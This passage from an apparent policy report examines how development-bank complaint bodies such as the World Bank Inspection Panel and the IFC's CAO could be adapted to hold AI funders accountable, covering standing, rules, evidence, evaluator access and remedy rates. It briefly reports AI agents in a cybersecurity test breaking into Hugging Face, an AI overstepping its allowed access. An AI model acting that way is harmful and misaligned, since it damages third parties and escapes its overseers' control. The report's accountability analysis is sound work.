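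The phrase "material link" has been disputed since the CAO's policy was in draft. According to the IFC's summary of the consultation on that draft, participants asked what the phrase meant and whether it covered an intermediary that underwrote a coal mine, meaning that it helped the mine raise money from others. The question is still open, and the World Bank's *Targeted Review of the IFC/MIGA Independent Accountability Mechanism (CAO) Policy* (2026) lists the intermediary tests among five issues that need attention. Inclusive Development International's *Civil Society Organizations Respond to CAO Targeted Policy Review* (2026) warns that a tighter definition could shut out affected communities, and objects to anyone drafting one in private.

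In a follow-up to its audit of the IFC's lending through intermediaries, the CAO reviewed 25 investments from 2017 to 2022 and found better management of environmental and social risk. It also noted the IFC's growing use of ring-fenced loans, which confine the money to chosen purposes. Such loans may well prevent harm, but under the CAO's tests they also shrink the group of people who can complain, because anyone harmed by the intermediary's other business is excluded. An AI funder could limit complaints in the same way by earmarking its grant or computing credits for a harmless research project while the developer spends the money it saves on something else.

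### When people are too afraid to complain

Some people are too afraid to complain, so the CAO's director general, the World Bank Group's president, the board or management can ask for an inquiry without a complainant, but must give written reasons. The case still goes through the ordinary appraisal, and the CAO investigates only if there are early signs of harm, of a broken policy and of a link between the two. The CAO has held inquiries of this kind into a tea company in India and a palm oil company in Honduras. When a mediation fails and the CAO knows of threats, it can also move the case to the compliance side without asking a complainant to consent openly.

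The Bank Information Center argues that this power allows the CAO to investigate in countries where governments restrict protest and free speech. The African Development Bank allows its use on broader grounds, including credible information of harm, a complaint to another lender about the same project, and a chance to learn something useful. The other three banks the task force examined do not give their complaint bodies this power. The task force let the boards choose whether to extend the power to loans to governments or keep it for private projects only.

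A body that picks its own cases has to defend its choices, and a government that borrows may see them as political. An inquiry can also put local people at risk if officials suspect them of talking, and without complainants there is nobody to say which remedy would help. But a system that relies on complaints works worst where repression is worst. The problem could be acute with AI, because some of the people with the most to complain about live under surveillance, possibly by software that a funder paid for.

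### What ties a funder to a harm

A lender can rarely deny its connection to a field flooded by a dam, because the dam has a site and a loan agreement, but an investor can much more easily deny its connection to someone harmed by a chatbot. The usual framework for such cases is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not a treaty, but the CAO's policy commits it to helping people get remedy in line with the human rights principles in the IFC's rules. The Guiding Principles distinguish three degrees of involvement.

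A company *causes* a harm when its own activity produces it, for example when a cloud company's data centre pollutes a river. The company must stop the harm and repair the damage.

An investor *contributes* to a harm when its own acts or omissions help someone else cause it. For example, it might press a developer to release a product before safety tests are finished. The investor must then end its own part, use its leverage to reduce the rest of the harm, and provide a remedy or cooperate in one.

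A harm may also be *directly linked* to a company's operations, products or services through a business relationship, even though the company did not contribute to it. A lender whose borrower breaks the loan conditions despite proper supervision is in this position. The lender does not have to repair the harm, though it may choose to help. It must use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, and try to gain more if it has too little. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how severe the harm is, how important the relationship is and whether leaving would make things worse for people.

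A funder's duty to provide remedy depends on whether it contributed to the harm or is only linked to it, so funders tend to prefer the second label. In 2017 the Thun Group, a group of large banks, published a paper arguing, in effect, that banks do not contribute to harm their clients cause. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drafted the Guiding Principles, publicly objected, and the UN human rights office also took the view that banks can contribute through their clients. Under Ruggie's test, contribution depends on how far the funder enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to prevent it were. An investor that is only linked to a harm at first may therefore come to contribute to it if it reads reports of the harm and does nothing.

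People filing a complaint should therefore not have to prove how involved the funder was. That depends on what the funder knew, which only an investigator with access to its files can find out. A plausible link between the funder and the harm should be enough at this stage, as it is when the Panel registers a complaint.

### Loans, shares and rented computing

The link between lender and harm is clearest when a loan pays for a single site. The contract names the site, the lender can attach conditions and inspect the work, and the people most likely to be harmed live nearby. The link is weaker when the harm happens elsewhere. If a development bank pays for a data centre and someone trains a harmful model there, the bank will say that it financed a building. A complainant could contest this because the CAO's definition of harm includes indirect effects, but the chain from loan to harm would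 be long, and the lender might know little about what its client's customers do.

Shares work differently because new equity pays for everything a company does, so an investor cannot claim that its money funded only the safe parts of the business. The CAO's rule on intermediaries reflects this. An equity stake brings the intermediary's business within scope without any need to trace the money. An investor's leverage, however, depends on the size of its stake and whether it has a board seat. A pension fund that buys a tiny holding from another shareholder gives the company no new money and has almost no influence over it. If every such holder had to answer complaints, the complaint body would spend its time on funders that could change very little.

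Renting out computing differs from lending because the customer pays the supplier. But the Guiding Principles cover harm linked to a company's services, so they apply to a cloud company even if it has lent nothing. A cloud company also keeps its leverage because a developer needs computing every day, whereas a lender can lose leverage once it has paid out the full loan. However, a supplier may not see what a customer runs on its machines, and cutting off a developer would also cut off its harmless users.

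The CAO's "material link" factors would carry over to computing fairly well. The body could ask what share of the developer's computing the supplier provides, how long the contract runs and whether the supplier built the machines for that customer. A company that dedicates a whole data centre to one developer is closely tied to that developer's products, but a company that only rents it a few servers for payroll is not.

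### Four test complaints

The table applies the lenders' rules to four imagined complaints, on the assumption that a funder had adopted them as they stand.

| Complaint | Panel's rules | CAO's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A: Residents beside a data centre built with a development bank's loan | Pass if two residents file | Pass, even for one resident |
| B: A person cut off benefits by an automated register that a public loan paid for | Fail alone; pass with a second person if the Bank may be at fault | Outside the CAO's remit, which excludes loans to governments |
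| C: A chatbot user harmed by a developer whose cloud supplier is also its shareholder | Fail, as there is no loan and no borrower's territory | Likely pass through the shares, uncertain through the cloud contract |
| D: A third party hit by a developer's AI agents | Fail, for want of a loan | Uncertain for a company, likely pass for people harmed through it if the funder holds shares |

**Complaint A** resembles those the bodies already handle. Residents whose wells are running dry can point to the site and the loan. Their main difficulty is establishing a baseline, because the company may blame drought or farming. They could also complain too late, since a data centre may draw far more water once its owner has filled it with chips, and by then the loan may have been closed for more than fifteen months.

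In complaint B, the claimant must find someone else whom the register has cut off and get past a rule that excludes matters for which only the borrower is responsible. If a new law made the claimant ineligible, the government is responsible and the Panel cannot help. If the register confused the claimant with someone else, and the Bank never checked that people could appeal, the claimant can allege an omission by the Bank. The claimant received benefits before, which helps show harm against the baseline. A first-time applicant whom the register turns down is in a weaker position, because the old system might have refused them too.

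The Panel would reject **Complaint C** at once, but it might pass the CAO's tests. Suppose the chatbot persuaded the user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Because the supplier owns shares in the developer, all of the developer's products are within scope, and a large stake would probably satisfy the "material link" test. If the chatbot runs on the supplier's machines, the cloud contract is a second tie. The body should consider both ties together. Otherwise the company could argue that as a supplier it has no say in its customers' products, and that as a shareholder it doesn't operate them. The complaint would more likely stall later, at the appraisal, where the CAO looks for signs that the funder broke its own policies, because a cloud company may have no policy on its customers' products.

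**Complaint D** has a real precedent. According to the independent evaluator METR, in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It would not be hard to link a funder to such a break-in if the funder held shares in the developer or supplied the machines on which the agents ran. A loan for a building elsewhere would not be enough to establish the link.

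It is harder to decide whether the victim company may file. The CAO's policy defines complainants as individuals or groups of individuals, and lost business is not obviously a social harm. If the company competes with the developer, others could also object that it is seeking an advantage. A company with lawyers can usually sue, so there is a reasonable case for leaving its own losses to the courts. But a body for AI funders should admit complaints from the platform's users, because someone whose private data the agents exposed may have no lawyer and no contract with the developer.

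### Harm spread thin, and harm still to come

Each of the four complaints has someone who could make it. The CAO refuses complaints that focus exclusively on global impacts on a global public good, such as the climate, since everyone on earth would have standing and no settlement could satisfy them all. But the emissions involved can be very large. In GlobalCapital's *IFC's fossil fuel lending breaks international law, NGOs argue*, campaigners estimate that 235 projects with IFC money, two of them financed through intermediaries, emit about 168 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, roughly as much as the Netherlands.

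AI could also do harm that is spread thinly across many people. If cheap generated text makes everyone's news a little less reliable, no single reader loses enough to complain. Rules that require each complainant to show a material effect will miss this harm, however large it is in total.

Both bodies accept complaints about harm that is likely but has not yet happened, so a family can object to a reservoir before it is filled. But the complainants must be able to say that the harm is likely to reach them. If a funded AI model might help someone make a biological weapon, perhaps with a small probability in any one year, nobody can identify the victims in advance, and no individual's risk would count as "reasonably likely". A complaint body modelled on the lenders' could therefore receive no admissible complaints about the most serious dangers that people attribute to AI.

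The lenders have two partial answers. One is an inquiry without a complainant, which could examine a danger of this kind. The other is general advice, which the CAO can give. After campaigners asked about the IFC's greenhouse gas emissions, the CAO published an advisory note in October 2024 to inform a review of the IFC's sustainability rules. The campaigners thought the note supported their case, but the IFC does not have to act on advice. The Panel cannot advise on the merits of a Bank policy.

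Advice has caused disputes even where the rules allow it. IFC management and the CAO have disagreed about how far the CAO may draw on information from outside its own cases, and the task force found that this sometimes weakened the advice's influence. Some campaigners also worry that management will cite general advice as proof that it acted properly in a particular case, though the task force found no sign of this in management's replies to investigations. For dangers with no identifiable victim, an AI funder's complaint body would need at least the power to open an inquiry based on credible information, and management should have to respond publicly to its advice by a fixed date.

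## Setting the rules and gathering the evidence

A complaint body needs a standard for judging the funder in a compliance investigation, and complaint bodies at development banks use the bank's own written rules. If a dam floods a village, for example, the World Bank's Inspection Panel examines whether a serious breach of the Bank's policies caused some or all of the harm, not whether the dam was a good idea.

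### Judging a funder by its own rules

Judging staff against the bank's own rules has practical advantages. The board approved the rules, so it cannot easily dismiss a finding that staff broke them. Staff also know in advance what investigators will look for. And investigators don't have to decide whether a city's electricity is worth a village's homes, a political choice they weren't elected to make.

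A complaint body's weakness is that it can only find breaches of rules that exist. If an alleged harm does not relate to any Bank policy, the Panel notes this in its report and does not analyse the harm further. The IFC's board applied the same logic when it ruled that the IFC's rules did not cover borrower protection.

The form of a rule also matters, because the Panel can apply the Bank's operational policies, procedures and directives but not its guidance notes or notes on good practice. The Bank could put a demanding requirement outside the Panel's remit by moving it from a policy to a guidance note. Staff might keep following it, but the Panel could not act if they stopped.

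This system protects human rights only indirectly. The World Bank Group task force judged the complaint bodies by criteria from the UN Guiding Principles, but left out the one on compatibility with human rights. It reasoned that compliance investigations already check whether the lender applied its environmental and social standards correctly, and that those standards address rights in various ways. This argument is fair for land rights, which the standards cover in detail, but poor for privacy.

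A funder also has a reason to promise little, since its staff can break only the rules it has set. Some lenders have partly dealt with this problem by basing their policies on outside standards. The *Good Policy Paper* (2024), by Accountability Counsel, a legal group that represents complainants, and eleven other organisations, collects 69 provisions that the groups consider the strongest in the complaint bodies' policies. Under one of them, the complaint body of the Dutch development lender FMO reviews compliance with FMO's policies, which draw on national laws, the IFC's standards, the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD's guidelines for companies. Relying on these outside sources makes it harder for FMO to weaken its rules quietly.

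At the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, the US government's lender for private projects abroad until 2020, investigators could ask whether staff had followed policies and whether the policies themselves were adequate to prevent harm. Accountability Counsel wants every complaint body to have the power to judge policies, because harm that occurs despite full compliance may be a sign of a bad policy. The paper covers written provisions, not how they worked in practice, so it offers no evidence that this power changed any policies.

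A complaint body for AI funders would need the power to criticise the rules themselves more than a development bank's body does, because its rules would be new and have many gaps. The board that approved the rules may well resent this criticism. The body could report breaches and gaps separately, so that management has to correct the breaches and the board has to respond publicly to the gaps.

### What the lending standards leave out

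Lenders set standards that their clients must meet, and their own policies require staff to check that clients meet them. Companies that the IFC finances must meet its Performance Standards, which date from 2012. Governments that borrow from the World Bank for projects must meet the standards in its Environmental and Social Framework, in force since October 2018. A complaint body examines the lender's checking, so it can investigate a lender over damage that a contractor caused.

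The IFC's eight standards cover risk assessment, labour, pollution and resource use, community health and safety, land and resettlement, biodiversity, indigenous peoples, and cultural heritage. The World Bank's ten cover the same topics and add financial intermediaries and consultation with the people affected. Neither set has a standard on personal data, automated decisions or the safety of AI models. The Panel's list of the harms in its past cases includes dams, resettlement, polluted water, sacred places and gender-based violence, but nothing about data or automated decisions.

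The gap would affect the four imagined complaints very differently. Neighbours of a data centre that drains their wells could rely on the IFC's standard on resources, which requires heavy users of water to limit the effect on other people. Someone cut off from benefits by an automated register would have less to rely on. The World Bank's framework requires borrowers to consider discrimination in access to a project's benefits and to manage the safety of services that a project provides. An investigator could build a case on those provisions, but they don't cover how software should make decisions or how people can challenge them.

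Almost no rule applies to chatbot users or to people whose data AI agents have exposed. The standards on community safety cover hazards such as unsafe structures, hazardous materials, disease and security guards. Commercial banks that follow the Equator Principles have the same gap, because those principles rely on the IFC's standards. According to its task force, the World Bank Group wants to harmonise the environmental and social rules of its public and private arms. This would be a natural time to add a standard on data and automated decisions.

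### Commitments that already exist

An AI funder would not have to start from nothing, since governments and companies have already written down commitments that investigators could use.

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from about fifty governments to companies that operate in or from their countries. In June 2023 the governments extended the guidelines on due diligence to technology and data. Due diligence means finding and dealing with risks to other people. The revised text covers financing technology as well as developing, selling and using it, so it applies directly to funders. Companies have no legal duty to follow the guidelines, but each government must run an office, called a National Contact Point, that hears complaints that companies have not followed them. The guidelines are broad, so a funder would need to turn them into narrower rules before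 an investigator could say exactly what it had failed to do.

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer describes the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Developers began writing these voluntarily, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, dated 10 July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A framework commits only the developer, not the banks or shareholders that fund the model.

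Outsiders can already test a developer against its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August report on the risk of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because a model can cross a threshold without causing harm, a complaint body would need to report separately on whether the threshold was crossed and whether harm occurred. Under the lenders' rules, it could not admit a complaint about the threshold alone.

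The White House accord is newer and vaguer. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

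The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

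An investigator could easily check whether a company hired an auditor on time. The promise about the board committee is much harder to break, because each company only "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes that wording from the White House.

The accord also barely covers funders. Google and Nvidia invest in other AI developers, but their promises concern their own controls. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest sellers of computing to developers, did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to it, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

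| Commitment | Date | Force | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Guidelines | Revised June 2023 | Voluntary for companies; governments must hear complaints | Funders and developers |
| Safety frameworks | Each developer sets its own | Voluntary at first; California now requires the largest developers to comply with theirs | Developers only |
| EU code, safety chapter | July 2025 | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act behind it is law | Developers only |
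| White House accord | September 2026, with deadlines in December and January | No penalties | Six signatories, for their own controls |

A funder can copy the lenders' two layers of rules. Its contract would require the developer to follow its own published safety framework, and an internal rule would require the funder's staff to check that it does. If the developer broke its framework and nobody at the funder had checked, the funder would have broken its own rule. A cloud company could do the same through its terms of use.

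### Three rules a funder could adopt

A testable rule states who must do what, by when, and what record they must keep. An investigator would struggle to check whether a funder has kept a promise to "take safety seriously". The board should also adopt the rules as policy, not guidance, so that the complaint body can apply them.

A rule on due diligence could read:

Before the funder commits more than $10 million in money or computing to a developer, a named officer must record the developer's safety commitments, the latest outside evaluation of its models, the serious risks these reveal and the conditions the funder has set in response.

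The investigator would first compare the date of the record with the date of the first payment. A record written afterwards is a breach. Judging the record's quality is harder, because an officer could meet the rule with a page of standard phrases. The investigator should look for the risk that later harmed the complainants. If the record omits that risk, the investigator should ask whether a careful officer could have found it in the evaluations, press reports and court filings available at the time. Anything that came out later should not count against the funder.

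A rule on incidents could read:

Every contract must require the developer to report a serious incident within three days, keep the records of the system involved for three years and give the complaint body access to them. Within ten working days of learning of an incident, from any source, the funder must decide what to do and record its reasons.

A funder whose contract lacks the clause has breached the rule, and an investigator can establish this quickly. The investigator would then list known incidents from the press, regulators and the complainants, and look for the funder's decision on each. The phrase "from any source" matters because a funder could otherwise wait for a report that the developer never sends. The rule does not require a wise decision, but a funder that recorded its reasons for doing nothing after five similar incidents would have trouble defending itself to its board.

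Public funders often pay for systems that decide who gets something, and for them a rule could read:

The funder must not release money for a system that decides on benefits, credit, jobs or housing until the operator has shown that everyone the system refuses receives the reasons and can appeal to a person with power to reverse the decision. The funder must check a random sample of refusals every year.

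An investigator can test this with a fairly small sample. Suppose that 5% of refusals went out without reasons. The chance that 59 randomly chosen refusals would all include reasons is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. So if all 59 include reasons, the investigator can be about 95% confident that fewer than one refusal in twenty lacks them. If several lack reasons, a larger sample will show how common the failure is. The investigator should also follow some appeals to the end, because an appeals process that never reverses a decision may be only a formality.

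The sample would also include people who never learned that software had refused them. However, the rule would not stop an operator from running a harsh system that explains its refusals well.

### From a broken rule to a harm

One Panel member leads each investigation, with a staff team and outside experts. The investigators read the Bank's project files, visit the site, meet the complainants and interview Bank staff. They also collect information from officials, campaign groups and other development organisations, and consult scientific literature on the alleged harm. If the complaint involves sexual abuse, they must keep what survivors tell them completely confidential. They check facts with the complainants and management throughout the investigation.

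For each allegation, the investigators must establish how the harm is connected to the project, whether the Bank followed its policies, and whether any failure to do so caused the harm. If a village pond filled with mud while contractors built a road nearby, for example, the investigators would need to show that the mud came from the roadworks and not just from a storm. They would then ask whether the Bank's rules required its staff to make the contractor protect the pond, or to notice the damage on a supervision visit, and whether the pond would have stayed cleaner if staff had followed those rules. The Panel looks for harm that resulted "totally or partially" from the Bank's failure, so a storm that made things worse would not clear the Bank.

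The last step is usually the hardest, because it requires judging what would have happened otherwise. In an AI case it would be harder still. The investigator would have to work out what the funder would have learned if it had followed its rule, whether it could then have made the developer act, and whether that would have prevented the harm. A cloud company that supplies all of a developer's computing could probably have forced a change, but a shareholder with a 0.1% stake could not. Evidence of the funder's leverage therefore also bears on causation, so the investigator should collect the contracts, the list of board seats and any record of the developer giving way to a funder in the past.

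### The records an AI case needs

Investigators can inspect a data centre's water pipes by visiting, but to find out why a model gave someone dangerous advice they need the logs, which record what people typed into a system and what it answered or did. An AI agent's log may list every command it ran. Companies often delete logs after a set period, partly to protect users' privacy. At the Panel, an investigation can start months after a complaint arrives, and the logs might be gone by then. A complaint body should therefore ask the funder to have the relevant logs preserved on the day it receives a complaint. Logs also contain other people's conversations, so investigators should see only the relevant part and keep it confidential.

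Investigators also need the version of the model that the complainant used, since developers update models often and may keep the same product name. To re-run the conversation, an expert needs that version with the same hidden instructions from the company, settings and connected tools. Even then the answers vary by chance, so the expert should repeat the test many times and report how often the harmful answer appears. Eight harmful answers in 1,000 runs would show that the system can produce such an answer and roughly how often, but only the log or the user's own copy of the conversation can show that it did so on the day in question.

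Evaluation records show what the developer tested before release, what it found and who approved the release. They may matter most when a developer knew of a danger. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The emails also showed executives calling for faster testing. A complaint body needs a right to see such emails, so that it doesn't have to depend on leaks as journalists often do.

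The fourth record is the funder's due diligence file, which shows what the funder knew and when. John Ruggie's test of whether an investor contributed to a harm, or was only linked to it, depends largely on those facts. Unlike the other records, this file is held by the funder, so the complaint body can get it without the developer's cooperation. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's policy, which Accountability Counsel quotes, entitles investigators to full access to the bank's staff and files, including electronic files. A body for AI funders could adopt that wording almost unchanged.

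The body would depend on the contract for access to the developer's records. Accountability Counsel recommends that lenders' financing contracts require clients to disclose information to the complaint body. An AI funder should secure such a clause before it pays, when it still has the most leverage. A refusal would also help the funder judge the developer.

Even complete records sometimes don't show who was harmed. Suppose that a hiring tool rejects 30% of the qualified applicants from one ethnic group, and that a tool meeting the funder's rules would have rejected 20%, all of whom the worse tool also rejected. The breach then caused a third of the rejections, but nobody can tell which ones. No rejected applicant can show that the breach probably caused their own rejection, because the chance is only one in three. The group can still show that the breach caused the rejection of ten in every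 hundred of its qualified applicants. A complaint body that had to prove causation person by person would find for no one, so it should have the power to make findings about groups, using error rates and comparisons between tools.

### How much outside evaluators can see and publish

In late 2026 two leading developers began giving outside evaluators much deeper access to their internal work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

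METR's first large study under these conditions shows how useful the access is. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR kept the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. The study's methods resemble those of a Panel investigation, and it took less time than the Panel's target of six months.

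Publication was the weak point. Anthropic can remove confidential information from METR's reports, although it has no veto over them, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help its competitors move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

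METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the evaluators would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge between these without seeing the evidence. Such redaction may be acceptable in a general study of risk, where the public mainly wants an expert's opinion, but it is less acceptable in a complaint, because the complainants need the evidence to argue for a remedy.

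OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agrees its scope with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Four evaluators with different skills may catch more than one would. But a company that helps define the scope influences which questions outsiders ask, whereas a complaint body takes its questions from the people harmed.

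The access also depends on the company's consent. In September, before Anthropic announced the October arrangement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The Panel's access is more secure because it comes from the board, and the managers under investigation cannot withdraw it. METR's staff, however, can watch a company continuously without waiting for a complaint. They could spot a danger before it harms anyone, which the lenders' bodies are poorly equipped to do.

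These evaluators examine developers, not the companies and governments that fund them, and they do not take complaints. Their reports could still help in a case against a funder. Under the sample rule on due diligence, an officer deciding on a new investment in Anthropic would have to record METR's view that the models may have crossed the early-warning threshold. If a related harm followed, an investigator could ask what the funder did after reading METR's report.

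A complaint body for AI funders and the funder's board should both see everything without redactions, under a duty of confidentiality. The funder or developer could then ask the body to withhold passages from the published report to protect security, privacy or trade secrets. Someone outside both companies, perhaps a retired judge, should rule on disputed passages within a fixed time, such as thirty days, so that disputes cannot delay the report indefinitely. The report should follow METR's practice of disclosing that redactions exist and whether a finding depends on them. If a finding does depend on them, the complainants' lawyer or technical expert should be able to read the withheld evidence under a confidentiality agreement. The Panel already lets complainants read its full report on similar terms before publication.

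## Getting harm repaired

After a complaint body finds that a funder broke its rules, the harm still has to be repaired, for example by cleaning a well or rebuilding a house. Someone has to promise the repair, pay for it and finish it, and the complaint body controls none of these steps. Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) contains the first count of how often lenders and their clients carry repairs through.

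### What happens to 100 complaints

The group's researchers reviewed all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 complaint bodies through 2022. They searched the bodies' published reports, agreements and action plans for commitments, which they define as explicit promises by the lender or its client to correct, repair or prevent harm. They also held 45 interviews about 25 of the complaints, mostly with community members and campaigners, asking what remedy meant to them and whether they had got it.

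Of the complaints that had closed, 15% led to at least one commitment, and 10% to at least one that the lender or client completed. For complaints that a body had admitted, the figures were 46% and 31%. Together these percentages imply that the bodies admitted about a third of the complaints, since 15 is 46% of roughly 33. The researchers also found that 73% of admitted complaints ended in an investigation report or a mediated agreement. A hundred complaints would therefore fare roughly like this:

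| Stage | Complaints that get this far |
|---|---|
| Someone files, and the case eventually closes | 100 |
| The body admits the complaint | about 33 |
| The case ends in a report or an agreement | about 24 |
| The lender or client makes at least one commitment | 15 |
| The lender or client completes at least one | 10 |

The share of admitted complaints with a completed commitment is 31% in the study's summary but 43% in its main text, which uses a smaller set of 448 admitted complaints. On that count, the bodies admitted only about 25 of every 100 complaints. The last row hardly changes, because 43% of 25 is still about 11.

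Not all of the other 90 complaints should count as failures, because some were presumably about procurement or other matters the bodies don't handle, and some were probably unfounded. But Accountability Counsel considers many of the admission tests spurious or inconsistent, and more complaints end at admission than at any later stage.

Even some of the ten successes are weak. The promise lenders most often kept was to change their own procedures, which accounted for 109 of 900 completed commitments. Another 55 were guidance notes or manuals. Only 35 were cash payments, while eight provided land and five provided housing. A single commitment can help hundreds of families, so these counts don't show how much anyone received. Still, a complaint can reach the last row of the table because a bank wrote a manual for its staff, even if the complainants got nothing.

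People who want something for themselves, such as cash or housing, do better in mediation. It produced 50 of the 69 promises of cash and nine of the 11 promises of housing, whereas compliance investigations produced 169 of the 176 promises to change a bank's procedures. Part of the difference is that companies that agree to talks are probably readier to pay. But an investigation also examines the bank, which tends to respond by changing its own procedures.

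One of the better results came from a mediation in Nicaragua. Sugar-cane workers complained to the CAO about widespread illness and deaths, which they blamed on a mill's labour practices and pesticides. They won health programmes, safer handling of farm chemicals and a joint committee to handle other workers' complaints, according to Accountability Counsel's *A mirror and a map for the next generation of Accountability Mechanisms* (2025). They could not get the company to stop aerial spraying, and some of the promised help with their livelihoods is far behind schedule.

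Outside help seems to matter a good deal. Campaign groups supported 13.5% of all closed complaints but 42% of those that led to a commitment. The bodies admitted 26% of complaints without such support and at least 65% of those with it. Groups probably choose the strongest cases, so their support may explain only part of the gap. Zvobgo and Graham (2020), in *The World Bank as an enforcer of human rights*, expected complaints to do better when campaign groups supported them. They expected the same of complaints about resettlement, severe environmental damage and indigenous communities, because the Bank has specific policies on these subjects. No equivalent policies exist for AI yet, so complainants will need even more help to frame their case under a funder's rules. A new body should have a budget for independent advisers.

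### Whose reports the figures rest on

Accountability Counsel works for complainants, so it has an interest in showing that the current complaint bodies fall short. But it has published its data, and several gaps in the data probably make the results look worse than they are. The study leaves out settlements reached outside the formal procedures, although the Inspection Panel closes about as many complaints that way as through its formal process. It also mostly leaves out the European Investment Bank's complaint body, which receives the second-most complaints but publishes little about results. The interviewees were not a random sample, and most had support from campaign groups.

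Weak monitoring also makes the results look better than they are. In the Panel's cases, 69% of commitments (284 of 412) were recorded as completed, compared with 50% at the CAO, 41% at the Inter-American Development Bank's body and 36% at the Asian Development Bank's. The Panel has some of the weakest powers to check on action plans, so its figure is based mostly on reports from the World Bank's own management.

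A geothermal power project at Olkaria in Kenya shows how far such reports can differ from what residents describe. The World Bank and the European Investment Bank helped finance the project, which displaced a Maasai community. After the Panel found faults in the resettlement and the parties went through mediation, the World Bank's management drew up an action plan and later reported that it had completed every action. It said that promises made by its client, the power company KenGen, were outside the plan and the Bank's oversight. Its final report highlighted five additional houses, but community members told the interviewers that 14 families had needed rehousing and that the new houses were inadequate. They also alleged that KenGen had paid people 40,000 shillings each to say that the work was done.

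*Glass Half-Full or Glass Half-Empty?* (Kunanayagam, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2023), written by Panel members and staff, describes the Panel's two objectives as giving redress to people harmed by Bank projects and holding the Bank to its policies. It also credits the Panel with making the projects it investigates more transparent and with producing lessons for the Bank. The World Bank Group task force judged that numerous Panel cases had led management to act. None of this conflicts with Accountability Counsel's figures. The Panel often gets the Bank to act, but much of the action is inside the Bank, and usually only management has checked the rest.

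The CAO instead measures the share of recommendations from its compliance investigations that IFC action plans adopt, which was 88% in the 2025 financial year (CAO, 2025). That rate is high, but it doesn't show whether the IFC carried the recommendations out. Accountability Counsel's *Charting the path of every single complaint* looked at 188 cases across the lenders in which investigators had found breaches, and could confirm in only 11 that anyone had monitored the recommendations. The registers have large gaps, so the true number is probably higher.

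Academic work on the Panel suggests that its results vary widely from case to case. *The World Bank Inspection Panel's 'Reparative' Spectrum*, by Desierto, Perez-Liñan and colleagues, combines data on the Panel's cases with six case studies. It describes the process as idiosyncratic and the results as resembling reparations. According to Bretton Woods Project's *New book examines key bank accountability mechanism* (2003), *Demanding Accountability*, a book on the early cases, covered projects that the Bank had cancelled and compensation it had raised.

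Complaints may also affect people who never make one. Mark Buntaine, a political scientist, published evidence in 2015 that the Panel's cases influence the Bank's later lending. This could be good or bad for poor countries, since a bank might prepare risky projects more carefully after a bad case or simply avoid the kind of project that attracts complaints. Neither response repairs the harm done to people by the earlier project.

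### An airport, a road and a chain of schools

In 2013 people living beside the airport in Phnom Penh complained to the CAO about a plan to expand it, because they stood to lose their homes. The airport company was an IFC client. Equitable Cambodia, a local organisation, supported the complaint, and interviewees said campaigners had taught them basic law, negotiation and the IFC's policies. In mediation, the residents persuaded the company to change the project so that it would not displace them.

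Residents told Accountability Counsel that local authorities had threatened and beaten them when they protested. The mediation's conditions also restricted protest, and one resident thought this made the CAO look as if it were siding with the authorities. But residents also said the threats diminished once the lender's side was involved.

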